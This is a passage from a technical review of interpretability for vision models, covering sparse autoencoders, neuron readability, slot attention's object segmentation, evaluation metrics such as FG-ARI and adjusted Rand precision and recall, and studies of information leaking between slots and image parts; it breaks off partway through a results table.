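Work on larger encoders has had similarly mixed results. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports that SAEs recover many visual patterns from DINOv2, but it also proposes that the network represents a concept by how close a vector lies to certain landmarks. If so, the SAE assumption that each concept corresponds to a single direction is only partly right.

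The images that activate an entry most strongly are weak evidence of its meaning, so Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAEs on pairs of images that differ in one property, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. If some entries represent striped bellies, at least one of them should switch on when the stripes appear. They matched each property to a group of entries because an SAE can split one concept into several, for example into stripes and bellies. For both CLIP and DINOv2, giving the SAE more entries improved the statistical match with human labels but tended to worsen the response to these controlled changes, and moderate sizes worked best.

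It is also unclear how to measure whether an SAE is readable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave a language model captions of image patches, along with how strongly one entry responded to each patch, and asked it to name the concept. A language model then used that name to predict the entry's response to other patches, and they scored the predictions. They checked this score in a user study and compared it with standard measures, including sparsity and reconstruction quality. The standard measures did not correlate with the new score or with one another.

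In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect reports that methods including probes and SAEs can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. Of the measures Klotz and colleagues tested, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

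### Are neurons already readable?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that people can study most neurons directly, without first untangling the network with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The essay presents this as a working hypothesis about both image and language models. Its image evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older classifier that supplied some of the best-known examples of neurons that respond to unrelated things. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata changed the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

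Much of the other recent evidence concerns language models:

- Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single dominant role, but some had several.
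- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Individual facts usually involved many neurons, though these generally represented related concepts.
- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide.

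Even when individual neurons are readable, there are still many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that, across 23 language models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the encoders that supply slots. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a transformer to compress many features into its residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and updates, but not into its MLP neurons. Slot attention takes its patch vectors from the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, these vectors could be hard to read even if every neuron in DINO were readable.

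There is also contrary evidence from vision. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in the image classifier AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier for people to understand. Cammarata might answer that AlexNet, like the original InceptionV1, has an outdated architecture, but the InceptionV1 results alone don't settle this.

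### Knowing the concept but not the object

Even if all these methods worked perfectly and every neuron or SAE entry had one clear meaning, entries describing the whole image would not show which colour belongs to which shape, because of the superposition catastrophe. Reading the entries patch by patch solves this, because "red" and "cube" would appear in the same place for a red cube. But two red cubes that touch would still look like one red region. Slots can separate the two cubes, but their masks don't show which properties each slot stores.

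It would therefore make sense to combine the two, for example by training an SAE on slot vectors. But no published study seems to directly compare slots with sparse features on the same images, and none seems to test which helps people more. A good test would use scenes with several objects of the same class, where Singal found that binding in ordinary transformers is weaker. Participants would name the properties of one of the objects and predict how the model's answer would change if that object were different.

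## Whether each slot corresponds to one object

Someone who reads a slot as "the red cube" assumes that the slot covers all of the cube and nothing else. That assumption is often true for simple synthetic scenes but often false for photographs, partly because the models make mistakes and partly because their training doesn't define what an object is.

### One tree or many leaves?

A tree can count as one object or as a trunk with hundreds of leaves, depending on what a person wants to know. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of counting trees in one task and leaves in another. Reconstruction doesn't determine which division is right, because a decoder can redraw a tree from one slot or from several. With a single slot, shared properties such as colour need to be stored only once, but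 splitting the tree across spare slots can still reduce the reconstruction error because they add room for detail.

FG-ARI falls both when one slot covers several objects and when several slots divide one object, so it can't reveal which mistake a model makes. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore report two further scores alongside it. Adjusted Rand precision (ARP) is the share of pixel pairs within the same predicted mask that also belong to the same true object. Adjusted Rand recall (ARR) is the share of pixel pairs within the same true object that also fall in the same predicted mask. Both include a correction for chance. In the notation of the ARI formula, with $P$ for pairs within true objects, $Q$ for pairs within predicted masks, $S$ for pairs within both and $E$ for the chance value of $S$, they are

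$$\mathrm{ARP}=\frac{S-E}{Q-E},\qquad \mathrm{ARR}=\frac{S-E}{P-E}.$$

ARI is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose an image contains four objects of four pixels each. One model uses two slots, each covering two whole objects. Another uses eight slots, each covering half an object.

| Grouping | FG-ARI | mBO | ARP | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slots, two objects in each | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
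| Eight slots, half an object in each | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The two models score the same on the usual metrics, but a person looking at one slot would mistake two objects for one with the first model and half an object for a whole one with the second.

### Too many or too few slots

Zimmermann and colleagues tested 225 combinations of training and test slot counts on CLEVR, with three training runs for each. CLEVR scenes have up to ten objects, so 11 slots are enough for the objects and the background.

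Models trained with far more than 11 slots had a high ARP but a low ARR because they split objects. The splits weren't random; some models, for example, used separate slots for the sides of a cube. Models trained with far too few slots scored badly on both measures because they merged some objects and split others. Changing the number of slots after training didn't fix either problem.

Models trained with about 11 slots still performed well with extra slots at test time. But Krimmel and colleagues found that performance declined when they added slots to models trained on simpler scenes, so the number of slots that can be added without harm seems to depend on the training set-up. Removing slots mainly lowered ARP, as expected when several objects must share a slot. Two other slot models showed much the same pattern on other synthetic datasets, including videos.

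Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to the right number of slots. Across the CLEVR experiments, it had a correlation of 0.88 with ARP but only 0.45 with ARI. Choosing the model with the best reconstructions will tend to avoid merged objects but may well produce split ones.

Changing the training task reduced splitting more. When models had to predict how a scene looks from another camera position, splitting became noticeable only with extreme numbers of slots, such as 48 for scenes that need five. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that this is because the parts of an object never change viewpoint independently, so separating them has no benefit. Supplying the objects' bounding boxes in the first frame of a video also reduced splitting. Both methods add information about which parts belong together that a single unlabelled image doesn't provide.

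### Textures, stripes and backgrounds

On CLEVR, most objects have a single colour, so a model can often find them by colour alone. In *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, Papa, Winther and Dittadi removed this shortcut by covering the objects in CLEVR and Multi-dSprites with complex textures. MONet then grouped pixels mainly by colour, so one slot could hold fragments of objects far apart in the scene. Slot attention blurred the textures but separated the shapes better, though it still split some objects. MONet's reconstructions were more accurate, which is further evidence that a model can reconstruct a scene well without giving each object its own slot.

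Papa and colleagues attribute the difference to the decoders. In slot attention, the same decoder produces an object's shape and its appearance, while in MONet a separate attention network produces the shape. They also found that slot size hardly affected how well either model separated objects. This weakens the argument that small slots are enough to make a model store each object in one place, although the researchers trained only two models for each size.

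Slot attention can also fail to give the background its own slot. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, trained the original model ten times on each of four synthetic datasets. On CLEVR6, its FG-ARI averaged 97.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. When they included the background in the score, the average fell to 63.0% and the standard deviation rose to 42.1 points, because some runs separated the background almost perfectly and others hardly at all. In the bad runs, every slot held a piece of background along with its object. A plain background contains so little information that the slots can share it with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

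More complex scenes produced different failures. On PTR, a dataset of objects made of several parts, slots often divided the image into stripes. Kim and colleagues think the model relied on position because it couldn't capture the objects' appearance. On ClevrTex, slots attended to conspicuous background patterns instead of the objects.

Their remedy first smooths each slot's attention scores with a small learned filter, on the assumption that an object's pixels lie close together. This filter needs no labels, and on its own it raised the CLEVR6 score with background to 89.9% and reduced the standard deviation to 2.2 percentage points. The full method also learns from the centre points of some objects in 10% of the training images. Adding these centre points raised the ClevrTex score from 55.6% to 59.4% but made almost no difference on CLEVR6.

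### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Models trained on pixels do much worse on photographs. A person in a white shirt and black trousers has two regions of very different colours, and the shirt may match a white wall behind it. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* argues that a model can reduce its pixel error quickly by matching colours, so training does little to make it find objects whose colours vary. Using a larger encoder didn't solve the problem.

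DINOSAUR therefore reconstructs the patch features of a frozen DINO network. If $h$ stands for these features and $z$ for the slots, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathrm{Decoder}(z)-h\|^2.$$

These features tend to be similar across an object even where its colours differ, so the shirt and the trousers can share a slot with less reconstruction error. Features from several other networks trained without labels also worked reasonably well, so the method doesn't depend on DINO in particular.

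In a comparison compiled by Chatzisavvas and colleagues, DINOSAUR scored much higher than slot attention trained on pixels. Its instance-level mBO was 44.0 on PASCAL VOC and 32.3 on COCO, while the pixel-trained model scored 24.6 and 17.2. On the MOVi datasets of scanned objects, the pixel-trained model did no better than dividing the image into regular blocks, and worse than k-means on DINO features.

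But features that make a shirt resemble a pair of trousers also make one person resemble another. Chatzisavvas and colleagues note that DINO captures what kind of thing a patch shows but isn't trained to distinguish between instances of the same kind. One slot can therefore describe three people standing side by side fairly well.

The choice of decoder affects this tendency. One version of DINOSAUR uses a small MLP to decode each slot separately, as in the 2020 model. The other uses a transformer that decodes all the slots together, predicting each patch from the slots and the patches before it. With the transformer, mBO on PASCAL VOC is 7.2 points higher for classes than for instances. With the MLP, the gap is only 1.4 points. On COCO, the gap is 6.5 points with the transformer and 3.2 with the MLP. A plausible explanation is that the transformer can infer much of the layout from the patches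 it has already predicted, so the slots need to supply little more than the category. The transformer still has higher instance scores because its masks fit more tightly.

The preference for categories seems to come mostly from the features and the decoder. Mask size could explain part of the gap, since class masks are larger and coarse predictions fit large regions better. But pixel-trained slot attention also makes coarse predictions, and its gaps are only 0.3 points on PASCAL VOC and 2.0 on COCO.

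Using more of DINO's layers doesn't remove this preference. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) runs slot attention separately on each of the last four layers, matches the slots whose masks overlap most, and combines them. In one example, slots from an earlier layer merged a dog with a person, while slots from later layers separated the two but included stray background. Combining them gave the dog and the person one clean slot each. On PASCAL VOC, the method raised DINOSAUR's instance score by 5.2 points and its class score by 6.4. Several people in a photograph still tended to share a slot, which Bock and colleagues describe as a general problem of object-centric models.

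### Merging slots and choosing how many to use

When two slots claim the same patches, the merging step from *When Slots Compete* can combine them. Chatzisavvas and colleagues measure the overlap between two attention masks $p$ and $q$ as

$$\mathrm{overlap}(p,q)=\frac{\sum_n p_nq_n}{\sum_n (p_n+q_n-p_nq_n)},$$

where $n$ runs over the patches. Each patch has a total weight of one to divide among the slots, so the overlap can't exceed 1/3. Two slots reach this value when they share every patch of an object equally and have no weight elsewhere. The method doesn't fix the threshold for merging in advance but estimates it from the overlaps that occur during training.

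The method replaces the two slots with a weighted average and adds their attention masks. If one slot has a total weight of 30 patches and the other has 10, the first counts for three quarters of the average and the second for one quarter. On PASCAL VOC, the weighted average gave DINOSAUR an instance mBO of 47.8 without any mask labels, compared with 45.9 for an equal average. Switching off surplus slots without merging them left the class score at its original level, so the benefit comes from combining the slots' contents and not just from having fewer slots.

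Merging also made slots easier to edit. In one set of examples, deleting one slot left part of the object in the picture because other slots stored that part. After merging, deleting the merged slot removed the whole object.

The overlap score can detect only slots that share patches. If one slot covers a dog's head and another its body, their overlap is zero and the rule doesn't merge them. Merging also can't separate two people who share a slot. The results on COCO fit these limits, with the class score rising by 4.0 points but the instance score by only 0.6.

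*QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with more slots than most images need and selects some of them for each image. It defines a slot's quality as the share of the slot's total attention that falls on patches where it has the largest weight of any slot. For example, if a slot has the largest weight on ten patches, with 0.9 on each, and a weight of 0.1 on each of 30 patches where another slot has the largest weight, its quality is 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75.

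During training, QASA adds slots in order of quality until the chosen ones cover 80% of the patches. It skips any slot whose attention falls mostly on patches already covered. Only the chosen slots contribute fully to the reconstruction. At test time, all slots compete again, and those that win no patches drop out.

On COCO, QASA had an instance mBO of 36.7, compared with 25.5 for the same model when all its slots took part in every reconstruction. A small network that predicted an object's class from its selected slot was right 59.6% of the time, against 47.1% for DINOSAUR. On the synthetic MOVi datasets, QASA did slightly worse than the best models with a fixed number of slots. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of object counts there, which makes a well-chosen fixed number of slots work better.

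QASA doesn't train on masks, but it bases its maximum number of slots on the largest number of labelled masks in an image. Its quality score can be calculated without knowing the true objects. However, the score measures how sharply a slot's region is defined, not whether the region is one object, so a slot that covers three people and nothing else gets a perfect score of 1.

### Using labels to choose the level of detail

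*HSA* (Madan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tree problem more directly by giving a model three sets of slots. On COCO, two slots separate foreground from background, six represent categories, and 11 represent individual instances. A person can then choose a level instead of guessing which one a slot represents.

Unlike merging and QASA, this method does use mask labels, for 10% of the training images. Training pairs each true mask $G$ with a slot's attention mask $A$ and reduces the Dice loss,

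$$1-\frac{2\sum_n A_nG_n}{\sum_n A_n+\sum_n G_n},$$

which is zero when the two masks match exactly. A further term encourages slots at neighbouring levels to agree. The labels did nearly all the work. In a test of the components, they raised instance mBO on COCO from 32.2 to 40.2, while adding the agreement term changed it to 40.0. Even labels for 1% of the images were enough for a score of 38.1, against 39.0 with labels for 10%.

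However, the same labels didn't improve every model. SPOT, a slot model trained partly to match the masks of an earlier copy of itself, scored 32.9 without labels and 32.5 with them. Madan and colleagues conclude that labels help only when a model learns the three levels together. The older models may instead have needed different training settings to benefit from labels, since on PASCAL VOC the labels made all of them worse at the instance level.

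Labels also fix one definition of an object when several may be reasonable. In some photographs, HSA separated ski poles from a skier and a plate from the food on it. Each pair was a single object in the labeled masks, so these sensible divisions were scored as mistakes.

### The best scores on photographs

The table shows mBO for models in the comparison by Chatzisavvas and colleagues. GLASS is a model that uses diffusion.

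| Model | PASCAL VOC, instances | PASCAL VOC, classes | COCO, instances | COCO, classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention trained on pixels | 24.6 | 24.9 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| DINOSAUR | 44.0 | 51.2 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| DINOSAUR with merging | 47.8 | 55.3 | 32.9 | 42.8 |
| QASA | 49.7 | 57.9 | 36.7 | 45.5 |
| SPOT with MUFASA | 51.3 | 59.8 | 34.8 | 45.5 |
| GLASS | 58.9 | 62.2 | 40.8 | 48.7 |
| GLASS with merging | not tested | not tested | 41.8 | 50.6 |

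HSA has a higher instance score on PASCAL VOC, 64.3, but it was trained with mask labels, and Madan and colleagues used their own evaluation set-up. On COCO, HSA scored 39.0 with 11 slots and 36.9 with the usual seven. These scores are close to QASA's, even though HSA was trained with labels.

A score near 40 is an average overlap of 0.4, which could come from loose outlines around every object, or from good outlines around some objects and none around others. The masks come from a coarse grid of patches, so some of the missing overlap is at the edges, as it is for the slot models that segmentation models outperform. But loose edges are unlikely to be the whole problem, because every model in the table scores higher on classes than on instances. On COCO, the difference is nearly nine points even for the best model.

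### How FG-ARI misleads

FG-ARI can change greatly when the masks improve only moderately. On MOVi-E, which has many objects per scene, merging slots doubled DINOSAUR's FG-ARI from 32.2 to 64.1. Its mBO was 39.6 with merging, compared with 35.5 for the MLP version of DINOSAUR without merging. Some of the gain in FG-ARI is probably real, because the model began with 25 slots and merged about eight per image, which would repair many split objects. But Chatzisavvas and colleagues consider the doubled score misleading and leave FG-ARI out of their main comparison because it favours masks that are too large.

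The bias is easiest to see in a photograph with one labelled object. FG-ARI then uses only that object's pixels, all of which belong together. A slot that covers the entire image puts these pixels in one group and gets a perfect score of 1 by convention. If a slot instead matches the object except for one pixel, which goes to another slot, the score is 0. With a single true object, $P$ equals the number of all pairs, so chance agreement $E$ equals $Q$. Every pair in a predicted mask also lies in the object, so $S$ equals $Q$ too, and the numerator, $S-E$, is zero.

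Many PASCAL VOC images contain only one large object, so using very few slots raises a model's average FG-ARI. This helps explain why the version whose slots die out had the highest FG-ARI in the clustering experiments by Joy and colleagues. It may also explain why SPOT has a lower FG-ARI than DINOSAUR on this dataset (19.7 against 24.8), although SPOT's instance mBO is about four points higher.

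FG-ARI is more useful on scenes with many objects, where a slot that covers everything scores badly. Even there, it needs a second score that includes the background, as Kim and colleagues' runs on CLEVR6 show. mBO scores only the best mask for each object, so it doesn't penalise extra slots elsewhere. Precision and recall identify splitting and merging better than FG-ARI or mBO, but papers on photographs rarely report them.

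### What one slot tells a viewer

In a CLEVR-like scene, a mask around one compact shape usually means that the slot represents one whole object, if the model was trained with about the right number of slots. The viewer also has to know that the training run went well, because another run of the same model may produce striped masks or spread the background over every slot. It helps to look at all the masks together, because half a cube can look like a complete object until the other half appears in a different slot.

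In a photograph, it is safer to interpret a slot as a region of similar features than as one object. A slot centred on a lone dog probably represents the dog or a part of it, but if there are three dogs, one slot may represent all of them. The number of slots therefore doesn't give the number of dogs, and the viewer can't assume that a colour or posture read from that slot belongs to any particular dog.

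## Whether a slot contains only what its mask shows

A slot whose mask covers only a red cube can still encode the colour of a ball next to the cube, so finding out what a slot contains requires testing its vector. *Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020) was an early attempt to do this, when researchers mostly judged slots by looking at reconstructions. It trained linear readouts on the slots and measured how many slots help encode each object and how many objects each slot encodes.

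### What the two masks leave out

The attention mask shows where a slot collected its features, but not what those features contained. Many small weights can also add up. Suppose a slot has a weight of 0.9 on each of 20 cube patches and 0.05 on each of 80 other patches. The other patches look almost black in the mask, but they contribute 4/22 of the weighted mean, almost a fifth. The displayed mask also usually comes from the last round, but the GRU carries over part of the slot's state from earlier rounds, when the slot may have covered several objects.

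The mask is one of the decoder's outputs, as *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning* (2024) describes, so it can't reveal anything that the decoder ignores. If the decoder gives no weight to the last ten of a slot's 64 numbers, those ten could store the ball's colour without changing the picture or the mask. Reconstruction training wouldn't remove the colour from those numbers, because storing it there doesn't increase the error.

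### When a slot must describe one object

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which this can't happen. It treats an image as the output of a renderer that receives $K$ lists of $M$ numbers, one list per object. The list $z_k$ describes object $k$, and $I_k(z)$ is the set of pixels that change when the numbers in that list change slightly.

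The renderer is compositional if no pixel depends on more than one object:

$$I_k(z)\cap I_j(z)=\varnothing \quad\text{whenever } k\neq j.$$

A pixel can belong to the cube in one scene and to the ball in another, as long as it never depends on both at once.

Compositionality keeps objects apart but doesn't stop one list from describing two things. For that, Brady and colleagues add a condition called irreducibility. Let $r(S)$ be the number of independent ways in which a group of pixels $S$ can change as the objects' numbers change. (Formally, it is the rank of the matrix of derivatives for those pixels.) The renderer is irreducible if, for every way of dividing one object's pixels into two groups,

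$$r(S_1\cup S_2) < r(S_1)+r(S_2).$$

Suppose two numbers describe a cube's brightness and horizontal position. Each half of the cube changes with both numbers, so each half has $r=2$. The whole cube also has $r=2$, which is less than 2 + 2, so the halves share information. Now suppose a single list contains one number for a cup's brightness and one for a lamp's. Each object has $r=1$ and together they have $r=2$, exactly the sum, which shows that the list describes two objects.

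The theorem assumes a smooth, invertible renderer with both properties, and a model that encodes each image into $K$ slots of $M$ numbers and reconstructs it perfectly. In the model's decoder, each pixel must also depend on at most one slot. Every slot is then an invertible function of exactly one object's list, so it contains everything about that object and nothing about the others.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a slot draws pixels from both the cube and the ball.

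1. The model reproduces the renderer's images exactly, so every group of pixels has the same $r$ in both. The slot has only $M$ numbers, so the pixels it draws can have $r$ of at most $M$.
2. The whole cube already has $r=M$, and the ball's pixels vary separately. The slot therefore has no capacity to draw the whole cube as well as some of the ball.
3. It must draw only part of the cube, and other slots must draw the rest. Since these parts depend on different slots, their values of $r$ add up to the value for the whole cube.
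4. By irreducibility, that sum is greater than $M$. But the whole cube has $r=M$, so the assumption was false.

This shows that each slot draws only one object. A slot also can't hold unused information about another object, because its capacity is limited. All $M$ of its numbers are needed to draw its own object, so any change to the slot changes some of that object's pixels. If the cube's slot encoded the ball's colour, changing that colour would change the cube's pixels, which would violate compositionality.

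The theorem doesn't require objects to be statistically independent. Coffee cups can appear mostly on tables, provided every combination is possible. In such scenes, predicting the table from the cup's slot is evidence of leakage only if the prediction is more accurate than the cup's true properties would allow.

To measure how far a decoder is from being compositional, Brady and colleagues multiply the strengths with which each pair of slots affects each pixel, then add up the products:

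$$C=\sum_n\sum_{k<j}\left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}\right\|\left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j}\right\|.$$

Here $f_n$ is the value of pixel $n$. The sum is zero only if no pixel depends on two slots. Among 180 small models trained on artificial data with two, three or five slots, those with both a low $C$ and a low reconstruction error separated the true objects well, as the theorem predicts.

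### Slots with room to spare

Slots usually have more numbers than an object needs. Brady and colleagues tested the effects of this on 100,000 images, each with two to four simple shapes on a black background. Five properties described each shape: size, colour, horizontal position, vertical position and type. They trained slot attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder that also decodes slots separately, each between five and 12 times. Every model had four slots of 16 numbers each.

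The researchers then trained small networks to predict the shapes' properties from the slots. One score measured how well each shape's best-matching slot predicted its properties, and a second score did the same for the second-best match. If each slot contains only its own object, the second score should be zero. Because a flexible matching procedure can find some agreement by chance, they also ran it on the true property lists and used the result to correct both scores.

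The second-best score stayed above zero for all three models, even in runs where the best-match score was high. Brady and colleagues present these scores as a scatter plot, which shows that the slots leaked but makes it harder to tell how much. The shapes' properties were independent, so correlations between them can't explain the result. Occlusion might explain some of it, because a slot that stores the visible outline of a partly hidden shape also stores something about the shape in front.

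Making the decoder more compositional had only a limited effect on the second-best score, so the researchers conclude that the slots' capacity also has to be restricted. They suspect that the decoder ignores the extra information in a slot, which would explain how masks can stay accurate even when slots contain more than their masks show. They didn't test this directly, for example by changing only the extra information and checking whether the picture changed.

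*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with a model trained with a penalty on spare capacity. A transformer, rather than a slot attention module, encodes the image into slots, and another transformer decodes them together. One training penalty is for pixels that draw on several slots, and the other, borrowed from VAEs, is for using more numbers than the model needs.

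Both scores in the table are based on how strongly each slot affects each pixel. The grouping score compares the resulting groups of pixels with the true objects. The separation score is high if each pixel depends mainly on one slot. Sprites is a dataset of simple shapes like those in the 2023 experiment.

| Encoder and decoder | Penalties | Sprites: grouping | Sprites: separation | CLEVR6: grouping | CLEVR6: separation |
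|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention, slots decoded separately | None | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot attention, transformer decoder | None | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer, transformer decoder | None | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, transformer decoder | Shared pixels | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer, transformer decoder | Spare capacity | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
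| Transformer, transformer decoder | Both | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

With slot attention, switching to a transformer decoder hardly changed the grouping but lowered separation by 18 points on Sprites and 32 on CLEVR6, a drop that someone who saw only the groups would miss. In the model without slot attention, most of the separation came from the capacity penalty, which supports the conclusion from 2023. However, the separation scores measure which slots the decoder uses for each pixel, so they can't detect information in a slot that the decoder ignores.

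A perfect separation score isn't always desirable. CLEVR objects reflect one another, so some pixels depend on two objects. The decoder that handles slots separately had the highest separation score on CLEVR6 but failed to reproduce the reflections.

### Reflections, shadows and a different guarantee

Photographs violate the 2023 theorem's assumption that each pixel depends on at most one object. If a kettle reflects a mug, the reflection's pixels depend on both. So do pixels seen through coloured glass and pixels along the edge where one object hides another. Shadow pixels on a table depend on the table's colour and on the shape of the lamp above it. The theorem also assumes that a slot's size exactly matches the number of values needed to describe an object, and nobody knows that number for real objects.

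These cases also make leakage harder to define. If the kettle's mask includes the mug's reflection, the kettle's slot has to store something about the mug to redraw that region. The slot contains only what its mask shows, but anyone who reads it as a description of the kettle alone will be wrong. The 2024 theory covers some of these cases because it allows a pixel to depend on two objects, as long as interactions between objects are simpler than those within an object. However, its proofs cover only fairly simple interactions between objects.

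*Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) bases its guarantee on how slots are distributed instead of on how pixels depend on them. Its module fits a mixture of Gaussians to each image's features, so each slot has a mean, a spread and a share of the features. Combining the mixtures from all images gives one large mixture, which describes the slots the model can produce. Kori and colleagues prove that this structure determines the slots up to their order and an affine transformation (a linear change, such as stretching or rotating, plus a shift).

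This theorem doesn't require each pixel to depend on only one slot, so reflections and shadows aren't an immediate problem. It also avoids computing $C$. Kori and colleagues estimate that using $C$ to train a network with only 500,000 parameters on batches of 32 images would take at least 125 GB of GPU memory.

But the result from Kori and colleagues is less informative about leakage. It implies that separate training runs should find essentially the same slots, though those slots could still leak in every run. They also assume a form of separation between slots, whereas in the 2023 theorem, separation follows from properties of the renderer and decoder. Their guarantee would still help someone reuse a readout across training runs, since the readout would need only a simple conversion.

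### Leakage that begins in the encoder

A slot that collects features only from the cube can still contain information about the ball if a vision transformer has already mixed that information into the cube's patches. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this mixing occurs between parts of a single object.

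In one study, researchers divided images of birds and faces into parts and computed a vector for each part in two ways. Late masking passes the whole image through the encoder and then averages the patch vectors inside the part's mask. Early masking prevents patches in different parts from exchanging information in any layer, so a part's vector depends only on the patches inside its mask. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each part's vector to predict attributes such as the colour of a bird's wing.

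If a vector describes only its own part, the wing's vector should predict wing colour much better than the head's vector does. Part specificity (PS) measures this difference. For the attributes of part $g$, it is

$$\mathrm{PS}_g=\frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k\in K_g^+}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k-\frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k\in K_g^-}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k .$$

$K_g^+$ contains the regions that match the part, and $K_g^-$ contains the rest. Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a classifier ranks images with an attribute above images without it. The final score averages $\mathrm{PS}_g$ over all parts.

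A low PS doesn't prove leakage, because a bird's head and wings often have related colours. Early masking leaves these natural correlations in place but prevents parts from exchanging information, so a higher PS with early masking than without it indicates leakage. The table shows results for CUB (bird photographs) and CelebA (faces).

| Encoder | CUB, late masking | CUB, early masking | CelebA, late masking | CelebA, early masking |
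|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With DINOv3 and late masking, the wrong part of a face predicted an attribute almost as well as the right part, with a difference of 0.036. Early masking raised the difference to 0.266 for faces, and from 0.019 to 0.070 for birds in the CUB dataset. Aniraj and colleagues think the early-masking scores are lower for birds because bird attributes are more strongly correlated with one another than facial attributes such as wearing a hat and smiling. They describe the increase on CUB as roughly threefold, but it is smaller for most of these encoders and only about a fifth for MAE.

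These encoders never saw isolated parts in training, so early masking probably makes their vectors less informative in general. That would tend to lower the scores for both right and wrong parts, so it can't easily explain why the gap between the scores grows.

Aniraj and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, where a prediction based on the wrong region could have serious consequences. For each of ten labels, such as a collapsed lung, they found the region whose vector gave the most confident prediction and checked whether it overlapped the area radiologists had marked. With RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, the two overlapped 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking.

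For a collapsed lung, the figure rose from 40% to 90%. But every encoder's score for this label is a multiple of 10%, so the test may have included only about ten such images. The average of 62% is still low, because any overlap counted, however small. Early masking can't prevent a classifier from relying on something inside the wrong region, such as a chest drain inserted to treat the problem.

The experiments tested averages over parts of one object, not slots that represent separate objects. The claim that slots built on these features leak in the same way is therefore an inference. Slot attention's learned map and GRU could filter out some of the information in the features. Separate objects may also share less information than the parts of one bird.

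There are still good reasons to expect some leakage. Slot attention is a form of late masking, because it collects features after the encoder has processed the whole image. Training also rewards leakage in models such as DINOSAUR, which learn by reconstructing the encoder's features. If the features of the cube's patches encode something about the ball, the cube's slot has to store that information to reconstruct them accurately.

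Some of this sharing may be what makes the features useful for finding objects, since patches of one object are easier to group if each carries information about the whole. MAE is consistent with this idea. It had the weakest binding signal in the probe by Li, Salehi and colleagues, and it has the highest part specificity on faces with late masking among the encoders in the table. But MAE is only one encoder, and the two studies measured different things.

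### Encoding each part separately

The most direct remedy is to encode each region separately, as OCCAM does with its cut-outs. Aniraj and colleagues built a two-stage version, in which one network finds the parts and another encodes each part on its own. On the X-rays, this raised the overlap rate from 58% to 76% but required roughly twice as much computation.

The result depended on assigning each patch to a single part. When patches could belong partly to several parts, the overlap rate fell to 28%, although on faces this softer version matched the best version's part specificity. Slot attention also uses soft weights, so encoding its regions separately would probably require assigning each patch to a single slot first.

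In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how much existing classifiers depend on leakage. They used models that explain a decision in terms of image parts, such as a bird's beak. They first ran each trained model with every part encoded in isolation, then retrained its last layers under the same restriction. The table gives accuracy on CUB, including two versions of their own model, IsoPartFormer.

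| Classifier | Normal encoding (%) | Isolated parts (%) | Isolated parts, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
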